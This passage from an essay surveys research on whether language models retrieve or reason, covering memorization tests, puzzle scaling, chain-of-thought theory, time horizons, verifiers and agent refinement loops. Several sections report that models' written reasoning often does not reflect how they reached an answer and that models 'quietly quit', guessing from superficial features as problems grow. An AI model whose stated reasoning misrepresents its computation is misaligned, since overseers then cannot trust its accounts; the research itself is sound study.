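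Models did worse on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, than on the 2024 one, while human contestants did better. As Sukhareva explains in *On Illusion of Thinking*, this suggests that models had benefited from seeing the older questions, rather than that the 2025 questions were harder. This is only a hint, because the two groups of contestants were not the same people.

Human controls also have a weakness, because the models had memorized many of the riddles and most of the people apparently hadn't. Fascendini and colleagues discarded eight answers because the person already knew the item. Someone who has told the cowboy riddle for years might also say "the horse is called Sunday" without listening to the end. A fairer comparison would first teach people the riddles and then give them the look-alikes. Without that step, the study shows that models behave differently from people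 who are new to the riddles, but not whether models are more easily misled than people who know them.

### Moving away from the training data by degrees

Comparing familiar and unfamiliar problems works badly if the unfamiliar ones are also harder. Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, asked three models to design finite automata, simple machines that read a string one letter at a time and accept or reject it. The models solved 84–90% of 90 problems from textbooks and university websites, but only 21–59% of 180 new ones. For instance, all three could build a machine that accepts strings whose third-to-last letter is *a*, but they all failed when the fourth-to-last letter had to be *a* and no double *b* could come before any *a*.

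The new problem combines familiar conditions in a new way, so the failure is evidence against any strong claim about models' ability to recombine what they have learned. But a machine that enforces two interacting conditions is also harder to design than one that enforces a single condition, and the researchers classed 41% of their new problems as hard. Even a student who had never seen any of the problems would probably do worse on the new ones.

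Chess allows finer steps between familiar and unfamiliar problems. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, collected 500 positions at each of three distances from known games. The familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players. For the intermediate ones, a program played ten random moves for each side and discarded any position found in the database. For the unfamiliar ones, it placed the kings and up to ten other pieces a side at random. There are around 10⁴³ possible positions, so it is very unlikely that any model's training data included one of these random boards.

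The rules are the same in all 1,500 positions, so a player who knows them should make legal moves in every one. With reasoning off or at its lowest setting, the models still proposed illegal moves. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 0.2% of the familiar positions, 8.2% of the intermediate ones and 51.6% of the random ones. Claude Opus 4.6's rates were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. A length limit cut off many of its answers on the random boards, and excluding those answers lowers the last figure to 54.3%.

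Difficulty is a confound here too, because the player to move was in check in 54% of the random positions and 0.4% of the familiar ones, and a player in check has few legal moves. Check explains much of the rise in illegal moves but not all of it, because every model made more illegal moves on random boards than on intermediate ones even when it was not in check. Pleiss and colleagues had no human scores for their positions, but they cite an experiment in which experts and novices looked for double checks on boards that used unfamiliar letters instead of the usual symbols. The players were slower but still made errors less than 1% of the time. That experiment changed the notation and not the arrangement of the pieces, so it supports the comparison with humans only indirectly.

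With a moderate amount of reasoning, GPT-5 made only legal moves in familiar and intermediate positions, and its share of legal moves on random boards rose from 35% to 87.6%. The quality of its play still depended heavily on familiarity. It lost the equivalent of about a tenth of a pawn per move in familiar positions and three pawns per move on random boards, where an illegal move counted as a loss of ten.

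Pleiss and colleagues suspect that reasoning mainly helps the model use what it has stored. They point out that GPT-5 wrote about five times as much text for a random board as for a familiar position, yet reduced its losses by a smaller proportion, 65% against 77%. This comparison is a fair measure of efficiency but an odd test of retrieval, because no model could have stored the right moves for boards that a program had just made up. A model that goes from 35% to 87.6% legal moves on such boards has learned the rules well enough to apply them, though slowly and with mistakes. The results fit a model that has a general but unreliable grasp of chess and plays much better where it can also draw on known games.

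### Making the same puzzle bigger

It seems that testers can avoid the trouble with variants by making a puzzle so large that no solution of that length is likely to be in the training data. The method stays the same, so a solver who understands it should only need more time. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves: 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

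Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) used this puzzle and three others to test reasoning models. It attracted attention for finding that accuracy collapsed completely beyond a certain puzzle size, and that the models began to reason less as the puzzles approached that size, although they had plenty of their token allowance left. According to Dubach's *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, giving the models the algorithm didn't help, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same size. The programmer Simon Willison, in his post *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, regarded the puzzles as a more thorough version of the many trick questions that expose models' failings.

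Critics objected to how the experiment scored answers. A model had to write out every move, and ITPro reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was allowed 64,000 tokens. A Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks takes 32,767 moves, which leaves fewer than two tokens for each, so no model could have succeeded. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution at all. When critics asked instead for a short program that would generate the moves, models succeeded at sizes that Apple had recorded as failures. But these successes don't show that the models worked out the answer, because many textbooks contain programs for the Tower of Hanoi and a model could have recalled one.

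The output limit doesn't explain every failure, because other researchers found that models still had trouble at about eight disks, where the 255 moves fit easily. But a solver that knows the method and sometimes slips would also collapse suddenly. Suppose it gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and one wrong move spoils the answer. It will then complete eight disks 77% of the time (0.999²⁵⁵), ten disks 36% of the time and twelve disks less than 2% of the time, although it understands the method equally well in each case. For this reason, the engineer Sean Goedecke objected, in a reply that Dubach quotes, that the puzzles test how well models follow algorithms more than the kind of reasoning that mathematics requires.

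The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, thinks this concedes too much. Computers exist to carry out long calculations without error, and he expects AGI to be at least as good at this as existing software. His argument bears on whether a language model alone can be AGI, but it does little to show that the models were retrieving. A model that fails to carry out an algorithm it has just been given already has the information it would need to retrieve.

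*RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that avoids both the output limit and the unsolvable puzzles. A program generates a grammar, which is a set of replacement rules such as "S becomes A B" and "A becomes C D". Replacement continues until only symbols like "t43" remain. The model must decide whether the rules can produce a given string of these symbols. Every question has a correct answer of yes or no. The rules are new each time, so the model could recall only the general method for checking a string.

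Most of the models did well on small grammars and short strings. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, solved one five-symbol string by listing every place to split it and finding rules that produced the parts. But as the grammars approached 500 rules, all eight models fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 70.4% overall.

With standard methods, the work grows with the cube of the string's length, so a string ten times as long takes about a thousand times the work. The models' reasoning grew much more slowly, peaked at around a tenth of the allowance, and then got shorter as the strings got longer. In the GPT-4.1 models, whose intermediate text could be read, the decline coincided with a switch from applying the rules to guessing from superficial features such as the string's length. The reasoning of o3 and o4-mini was hidden, but its length followed the same pattern.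 Petty and colleagues call this "quiet quitting".

The best-supported part of Apple's result is the drop in effort, which RELIC reproduces without the disputed scoring. This is a serious weakness in a system that people want to trust with long tasks, but it is not the one described in the premise that AI only retrieves. The models could solve problems under rules nobody had written down before, but failed when the problems needed more calculation than they carried out. The OpenAI scores in RELIC date from April and May 2025, so they show where the limit was for models that are now a year and a half old.

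## What computation adds while a model is answering

Developers can give a model more computation on a question in two ways. They can let it write a longer chain of thought, in which each step can use the results of earlier ones. This helps when a solution takes many steps that depend on each other. They can also have the model make many separate attempts and then pick one of the answers, which helps when the model is occasionally right and there is a way to recognize a right answer.

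### Why written steps help

Suppose there are five cups in a row and a list of instructions for rearranging them. To find out which cup ends up first, most people would follow the instructions in order, because each one acts on the arrangement left by the previous one. The serial depth of a calculation is the number of operations that have to happen one after another.

Nearly all LLMs are transformers, networks built around the attention mechanism. In one forward pass, each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, so the number of layers limits how many steps the network can perform in sequence. A longer list of instructions adds tokens, which the network processes in parallel, but it adds no layers. The network could take a shortcut by merging neighbouring instructions in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, which reduces 1,000 instructions to one in ten rounds. But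 a million instructions would take twenty rounds, and a long enough list would need more rounds than any fixed number of layers can perform.

Writing out the steps removes this limit, because the next pass takes the written arrangement as input at its first layer and can use all its layers for the following instruction.

Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that the range of problems a transformer can solve depends on how many steps it writes before answering. With no steps, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are roughly the problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve, even if the circuit gets wider as the input grows.

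| Steps written for an input of *n* tokens | What an idealized transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* (20 for a million tokens) | Little or nothing more |
| About *n* | Also everything that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can solve in one reading of the input, including the cups |
| A fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³ | Exactly the problems that ordinary algorithms solve in polynomial time |

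Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer that writes *T* steps can compute anything that a circuit of *T* simple logic gates can. In their construction, each written token records one gate's output, and the next pass looks up the values the next gate needs.

Both results rest on idealizations. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer stores numbers with slightly more digits as the input grows, divides its attention equally among the tokens it selects, and uses a modified form of a standard component. Li and colleagues allow different weights for each input length. The claim that a transformer without steps cannot solve the cup problem also depends on an unproved conjecture in complexity theory that most experts believe. Most importantly, the theorems prove that suitable weights exist, not that training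 will find them.

The theory also describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, so it doesn't predict that a network with 100 layers must fail on 1,000 instructions. Such a network might have enough layers for the ten rounds of merging. Experiments have to show whether networks learn such shortcuts. The small networks that Li and colleagues trained on the cup problem mostly did not. Without written steps, they were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing one cup in five, but with steps they solved it well. As a control, the researchers trained other networks to predict the same intermediate arrangements without reading them back as input. This did not work well either, so the networks needed to reuse their results, not just train on more examples of them.

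### Dots in place of words

Extra text might also help by letting the network do more computation, whatever the words are. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested this by replacing the written steps with a row of dots. They gave a small transformer a list of number groups and asked whether any three of them added up to zero, counting only the last digit of each sum. On the hardest lists, the transformer failed when it had to answer at once but reached 100% accuracy with dots. The problem suits dots because the network can add up a different pair at each dot and then check all the sums together.

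The network learned to do this only after training on worked solutions that split the problem into such independent parts. It did not learn to do so from solutions whose later steps depended on earlier ones. Commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5, did no better on ordinary questions with dots than without them.

Larger models have since started to benefit without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (*Reading Between the Dots*, 2026) inserted dots or counting sequences between a question and its answer. On chains of simple equations, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Across four kinds of task, they could recover the intermediate values of the calculation with 82–94% accuracy from the networks' internal states at these positions. They also replaced DeepSeek's internal states at the dots with those from a question that had the same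 arithmetic but a different intermediate value. The model's answer changed 35% of the time and became the other question's answer in 6% of cases, so the network was using what it had computed at the dots.

But dots cannot replace every chain of thought. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC⁰ even if the number of dots grows polynomially with the input's length. Dots let the network do more calculations in parallel but not more in sequence, because a dot carries no result back to the bottom layer.

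This limits Kambhampati's idea that the words in a chain of thought hardly matter. He may be right where the text helps the model recall something or gives it more room to compute. But if a problem needs more serial depth than the network has, the text must carry intermediate results in some form, though people may not be able to read them.

### Whether the text describes the calculation

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training data for one group contained only mazes and their solutions. For a second group, it also included a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had found each path. For a third group, the researchers swapped these records between mazes, so each one described a search through the wrong maze.

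| Training examples | New mazes solved | Correct solutions with a valid search record |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | – |
| Solutions with the right record | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Solutions with another maze's record | 83.3% | 0% |

The swapped records helped as much as the right ones, so their content cannot explain the improvement here. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct solutions, raised the third group's score to 99.5% while its records remained entirely invalid. A model can therefore produce text in the form of a search and then give a correct answer that it did not find by that search. These networks were tiny and trained only on mazes, so the result does not show that the words are equally irrelevant in a commercial model.

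In larger models, researchers have measured how much individual steps matter. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, slightly changed the numbers in one step and recorded how much the model's confidence in its final answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered too, and averaged the sizes of the two effects:

score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|).

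On a standard set of mathematics problems, more than 30% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's scored 0.005 or less, meaning the change moved the model's confidence by at most half a percentage point. Deleting the lower-scoring half of the steps reduced accuracy only slightly, but deleting the highest-scoring steps reduced it quickly. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that models often settle on an answer well before they stop writing. Stopping them at that point shortened the text by up to 55% and barely affected performance.

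A written step can be genuine even if it has little effect on the answer, as when a person checks a sum twice. How much the text matters depends on how hard the problem is for the model. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B, a small model, inserted an error into one step, and had the model continue from there. On primary-school mathematics, the error led to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases. The rate was 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks, and 64.5% when the researchers changed numbers or operations in harder arithmetic. The model could evidently solve the easy problems without its written steps but relied on them for the hard ones, as one would expect if written steps make up for limited serial depth.

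Training also affects how much a model's answer depends on the steps it writes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that 74–88% of the steps written by OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini were necessary for its answer on five of six tasks, compared with less than 18% for general-purpose models. Quanta Magazine notes that OpenAI does not publish its reasoning models' raw chains of thought, so the o4-mini figure presumably describes steps in its visible answers.

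### What this leaves of "reasoning"

The claim that "the model reasons" is often false if it means that the model reached its answer through the text it printed. Pfau's co-author William Merrill told Quanta that there is "no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense."

But a model that writes misleading text may still have computed its answer rather than retrieved it. Valmeekam and colleagues generated their mazes at random, so the networks could not have memorized the paths. The networks solved most of the mazes while writing nonsense, so they must have worked out the paths somewhere other than in the visible text. Brauer and colleagues observed similar computation more directly. Their models computed intermediate values that appeared nowhere in the question and used them to reach the answer. If reasoning means deriving intermediate results and building on them, language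 models reason, though not always in words.

A stricter sense of reasoning requires a system to apply a method reliably, including to problems larger than those it trained on. The maze networks failed this test. Valmeekam and colleagues trained one on mazes with A* search records of up to 3,500 tokens. It solved 68% of new mazes in that range but only 16% of those with records of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, even though it had trained only on correct records. This supports Kambhampati's claim that trained skills fade quickly as problems grow, at least for small networks. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta that people want AI to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. His standard is more useful for forecasting because researchers can measure it without reading the chain of thought.

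### How much models can do without writing anything down

If models needed long chains of thought for anything beyond recall, they would do badly on such tasks when they had to answer at once. Researchers measure how well models do with a 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time.

A December 2025 post, narrated on the podcast *LessWrong (Curated & Popular)* (2025), estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve half of the math problems that take people 3.5 minutes, without writing out any steps. The minutes are rough because Opus 4.5 estimated how long people would take. The post also found that this 50% horizon had been doubling every nine months. At that rate, the best models would have reached about seven minutes by September 2026.

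GPT-6 Astra appears to have gone well beyond that. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (September 2026) concludes that Astra's 50% horizon without written steps is between eight minutes and an hour, and probably 15–40 minutes. The researchers used 37 sets of tasks, 31 of which required only a single-token answer. They told Astra to answer immediately and confirmed that it used no hidden reasoning tokens. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to its success rate as tasks got longer, and took the horizon to be the task length at which the curve crossed 50%.

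Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets, and the suite had too few long tasks to show where its performance would drop. On the short-answer tasks, the fitted curve crossed 50% at 2.5 hours, with an uncertainty range that had no upper limit. The researchers added ten imaginary sets of tasks, lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. Leaving out the real sets on which Astra's scores hardly varied gave 9.2 minutes instead.

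One reader objected that nothing in the data supported the assumption of total failure. The researchers replied that Astra already did badly on some much shorter puzzles, and that adding even one imaginary set of 32-hour tasks would lower the estimate to 1.6 hours. Both points are fair, and the choice of imaginary tasks clearly has a large effect on the result. The lower end of the range is more reliable than the middle. The UK's AI Security Institute separately estimated 30 minutes for mathematics alone.

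The comparison with GPT-5.5, whose horizon on these tasks was about 3 minutes, does not depend on imaginary data:

| Task, answered without written steps | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Predicting the result of a software test | 54% | 98% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

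The short-answer sets are public, so contamination may have raised some of these scores. The abilities are also very uneven, which a single figure in minutes doesn't show. Astra's horizon for 80% success was only about a minute and a half, even on the fit that gave 19 minutes for 50% success. Astra also still benefited from filler, with 500 counting tokens adding 12 percentage points to its score in competition mathematics.

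*Think Fast*, a paper by the same team from earlier in 2026, used data through April to forecast horizons without written steps. Its median prediction was that they could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra passed 7 minutes more than a year early and may already have reached 30.

One possible explanation is that Astra has more serial depth in a single pass. Unlike dots, a looped transformer adds serial depth, because it sends each token through the same layers several times. The machine-learning writer Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice to get the depth of 44 without adding weights. The Information reported that Astra works this way, which OpenAI has not confirmed. But OpenAI's chief scientist said that the depth of its current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so depth has at most doubled since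 2023. Raschka attributes most of Astra's success to better training methods and data. If so, the network has learned through training to do in one pass what earlier models had to write out, and the computation needed at the time of use for a given task is falling.

### Many attempts and an imperfect checker

Repeated attempts work differently, because no attempt builds on another. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

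1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If a model has a 2% chance of answering correctly on each independent attempt (*p* = 0.02), the chance that at least one of 100 attempts (*k* = 100) is right is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

The formula applies to one problem with a known *p*, and using an average success rate for *p* can give misleading results. Suppose that on each attempt a model has a 4% chance of solving any problem in half of a set, and no chance of solving the rest. Its average is still 2%, but a hundred attempts per problem will solve only about 49% of the set, and no number of attempts will solve more than half.

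Somebody or something also has to find the right answer among the wrong ones. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer but also wrongly accepts 1% of the bad ones. In each attempt, the chance of a right answer that passes is 0.02, and the chance of a wrong one that passes is 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098. The probability that an accepted answer is right is therefore

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.0098) ≈ 0.67,

or about two in three. More attempts make it likelier that the verifier will accept something, but they do nothing to improve these odds. If the model stops at the first accepted answer, a hundred attempts give it a right answer about 64% of the time instead of 87%, and no number of attempts can take it past 67%.

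The same verifier does much worse on harder problems. If only one attempt in 1,000 is right, about ten of the 999 wrong ones will also pass, so an accepted answer is right only about 9% of the time. Repeated attempts can turn a very weak solver into a strong one when checking is close to perfect, as with formal proofs, but when checking is merely good, the rarest correct answers are outnumbered by wrong ones that pass. Running the verifier again helps only if it makes different mistakes the second time, and a wrong program that passes a set of tests once will normally pass the same tests again.

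### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Success over many attempts is also the main test in a dispute about how reasoning models get their skill. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or it might only make the model more reliable at finding solutions it already found occasionally. Researchers therefore compare a base model with its trained version on pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

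Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that the trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but that the base models caught up and overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. To see how this can happen, suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises its chance on the first to 90% but lowers its chance on the second to zero. Average success on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But given 100 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both and the trained model only one.

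*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why ordinary training would have this effect. The model learns from its own attempts, so if it never solves a problem, there is no success to reinforce. As it favours the solutions that worked, its attempts become less varied and some rare solutions disappear. This explanation fits the earlier finding that a base model could match its trained version in mathematics when its answer began with "Okay", because the base model already had the skill.

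*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that the pass@*k* test counts right answers that came from wrong reasoning. This is a real problem at large *k* because answers in the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. When the researchers also required the written reasoning to be correct, the trained models did better than the base models at every *k*. The stricter test excludes lucky guesses, but the written reasoning it checks may not be how the model reached its answer.

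The result may also depend on the subject. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) finds that current training mostly preserves the range of problems a base model can solve, in mathematics and elsewhere. But it cites researchers who think this holds only in fields where the base model was already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can add much more in others. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* argues that training can extend the range if some outside structure makes the first successes possible. The limit that Yue and colleagues found therefore seems to apply to a particular way of training rather than to all reinforcement learning.

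The dispute matters less to the claim about AGI than it seems to, because a more reliable model can need much less computation. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt needs 114 attempts and a perfect verifier to have a 90% chance of finding the answer. If training raises its chance to 90% on the first attempt, it no longer needs the other 113 attempts or the verifier to find the answer.

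On long tasks, making a model more reliable is nearly the same as giving it a new ability, because small error rates compound, as they do in the Tower of Hanoi. If a task has 1,000 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time needs about three attempts, on average, to finish once. At 95%, it would need about 2 × 10²² attempts, so although it could do the task in principle, nobody could run it often enough to see it succeed.

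## What an agent gains by acting, checking and trying again

Small error rates ruin long tasks only when mistakes go uncorrected, and an agent can find and correct many of its mistakes as it works.

### The loop, step by step

Most agents run some version of this loop:

1. Observe: the harness shows the model the goal, the current state of the work and any notes.
2. Propose: the model writes its next action, such as a command or a change to a file.
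3. Act: the harness carries out the action and collects the result.
4. Check: a verifier compares the result with the goal.
5. Record: the harness saves the action, the result and the verdict.
6. Revise: the model uses the record to change its plan.
7. Stop: the loop ends if the check succeeds or the budget runs out. Otherwise it goes back to the beginning.

A model without tools can imitate much of this in its chain of thought by proposing an answer, criticizing it and revising it. But it cannot act, so everything in its chain of thought comes from the prompt, the weights and the random choice of tokens. Acting brings in information that was in neither the prompt nor the training data. The agent in the shopkeeper's example found the stray comma only because it opened the file of takings. Running a test is also an action in this sense, because the result depends on what the program does,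 not on the model's prediction.

### Reviewing one's own answer

Intrinsic self-correction means a model reviewing its own answer with no new information. In 2023 Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems this way. In 2024 Kamoi and colleagues argued that the literature overstated the benefits because of unfair comparisons and set-ups that were impractical in real use. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, recount this history and add that some reported gains depended on feedback from the answer key.

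A review can spoil right answers as well as repair wrong ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured both effects in 29 models with publicly available weights. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *r* the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*.

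Llama-3.1-8B first got 17.4% of a set of school arithmetic problems right. When it reviewed its answers, it corrected 35% of the wrong ones and spoiled 19% of the right ones, which raised its accuracy to 43%. The larger Llama-3.1-70B, answering yes-or-no questions about short passages, also corrected 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5% of the right ones. But its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because it had started at 89% and so had far more right answers to spoil. Review lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the yes-or-no questions, 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect.

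Review works best when an answer is much easier to check than to find. Stav and colleagues gave five models logical formulas and asked for true-or-false values that would make each formula true. Finding such values can take a long search, but checking them only requires putting them into the formula. Review removed about 66% of the errors on average, and raised Claude Haiku 4.5 from 76% to 94%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro critiqued each answer before revising it, but improved only from 34.2% to 35.4% because it corrected 10.6% of all its answers and made 9.3% wrong.

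Reasoning models already review their work as they write, which may be why Stav and colleagues found smaller gains in the strongest model they tested. Even models without reasoning training can sometimes recover when researchers plant errors in their reasoning, according to *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025). So the finding that models cannot correct themselves no longer holds in general. They can often correct a mistake when the prompt and the weights contain what they need to recognize it, but more review will not help if they can find the mistake only by checking the file.

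### Using feedback from outside

Outside feedback can show a model exactly what is wrong, but the model still has to fix it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, gave 19 models writing tasks with strict requirements, such as an exact number of words or a given word in a given position. After each draft, a program listed every requirement the text broke. The models could revise up to eight times.

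Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. Even when four small models revised identical drafts, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 42 to 77 percentage points more often than the others, so differences in first drafts do not explain such gaps. The benefit of a loop therefore depends heavily on the model. On these simple tasks, the best models of 2026 can nearly always use complete and correct feedback, but agents doing real work seldom get feedback that good.

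### Refinement loops

In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call the refinement loop the central theme of 2025's progress towards AGI. The loop uses feedback to improve a program a little at a time. In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In a refinement loop, a model first proposes many candidate rules, often as short programs. The harness tests them on the example pairs and gives the model feedback, which the model uses to revise its candidates. This repeats until one candidate reproduces every example, and the harness then applies it to the new grid.

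The company Poetiq built a refinement harness around Gemini 3 Pro. The harness raised the model's score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

This loop helps by replacing the model's guess about what a rule would do with an exact calculation. Unlike opening the shopkeeper's file, running a candidate rule reveals no new fact about the world, because the example pairs were in the prompt from the start. A wrong rule can fit all the examples and still fail on the new grid, so they are an imperfect check.

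Chollet and colleagues conclude that current reasoning systems can reliably automate a kind of task if the task provides feedback that software can verify and the training data covers the necessary knowledge. They consider the dependence on training data a weakness that people do not share to the same degree. Their view is a more defensible version of the premise that current AI only retrieves, because it is compatible with a model solving new problems, provided the model has familiar material to work from.

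### Evolving programs with AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, runs a refinement loop over a whole population of programs. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain, a person first supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate program and scores the result. The system then repeats five steps:

1. Choose a program from the database, plus a few others as inspiration.
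2. Put them into a prompt along with their scores.
3. Have an LLM write a change to the chosen program.
4. Run the changed program and score it.
5. Save the new program and its score in the database.

The best-known result concerns matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices by the schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of single numbers, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. (Other methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but programmers cannot apply them recursively to larger matrices, which is what makes Strassen's method valuable.)

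AlphaEvolve found this method by evolving a program that searched for such methods, starting from a standard search program and making 15 successive changes. This uses the LLM efficiently, because one slow, compute-intensive call can produce a search program that then tries millions of candidates with little compute for each. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that the LLM's weights stay fixed throughout, so the discovery happens entirely at the time of use. AlphaEvolve is therefore one of the clearest examples of what the claim about AGI describes, in which a model of limited ability, run in a loop with a lot of computation, produces something that was not in the training data.

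It is harder to tell how much the loop itself contributes. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solutions on most of them and improved on several. They found it very good at problems that needed the right combination of standard ideas, but probably unsuited to problems that needed deep new ideas.

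Expert advice also made a large difference. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve searched for the smallest set of points with a certain geometric property and got stuck well short of the best known answer. When told how small such a set could be, but not how to build one, it improved immediately and eventually reached that size.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, studied 121 runs of four similar systems, each with 100 rounds. They took 15 unfinished programs from the mathematical runs and adjusted only the numerical settings, using 24 evaluations for each program. Thirteen of the 15 adjusted programs matched or beat the final result of the full run. The later rounds may therefore contribute few new ideas, and software that uses much less computation could often do the same work.

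### Why checking matters more as tasks get longer

Suppose a task has 100 steps, the model gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Now add a check after each step that catches 90% of mistakes and never rejects correct work, and allow one retry whenever it finds a mistake. The check misses a mistake in 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of steps. In another 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.00009, it catches the mistake but the retry is wrong too. So the chance that a step ends up wrong is 0.00109, and the chance of finishing the whole task is

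(1 − 0.00109)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

Further retries would add less than one percentage point, because nearly all the remaining failures are mistakes that the check missed. A check that caught 99% of mistakes would help much more, raising success to 98% after one retry.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, so a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt was. But a model that made a mistake because it misunderstood something will probably repeat it. If a retry fails 80% of the time after a first mistake, the chance that a step ends up wrong rises to 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.8 = 0.0082, and the chance of finishing the task falls to 44%, only seven percentage points higher than without retries.

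The check can also be based on the same misunderstanding that caused the mistake, especially if the same model does the checking. If the check catches only 30% of mistakes, the task succeeds about half the time, even when the retries are independent.

Correlation between different steps has the opposite effect. A model that completely misunderstands one task in a hundred and makes no mistakes in the rest gets 99% of steps right on average and finishes 99% of its tasks. A success rate per step is therefore a poor guide to performance on long tasks unless we also know whether the mistakes cluster.

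### A million checks: the Bun port

Bun is a program for running and testing software written in JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that the job took 11 days, with one engineer supervising up to 64 copies of Claude at a time, and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, but the Rust version has been in wide use. Willison (2026) found convincing evidence that his own copy of Claude Code contained it.

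The agents translated all 1,448 files before any of the new code worked. Even if they had got 99.9% of the lines right, more than 500 would have been wrong, so the project depended on finding mistakes. The Rust compiler found the first batch of about 16,000 errors, and the harness divided them among the agents to fix.

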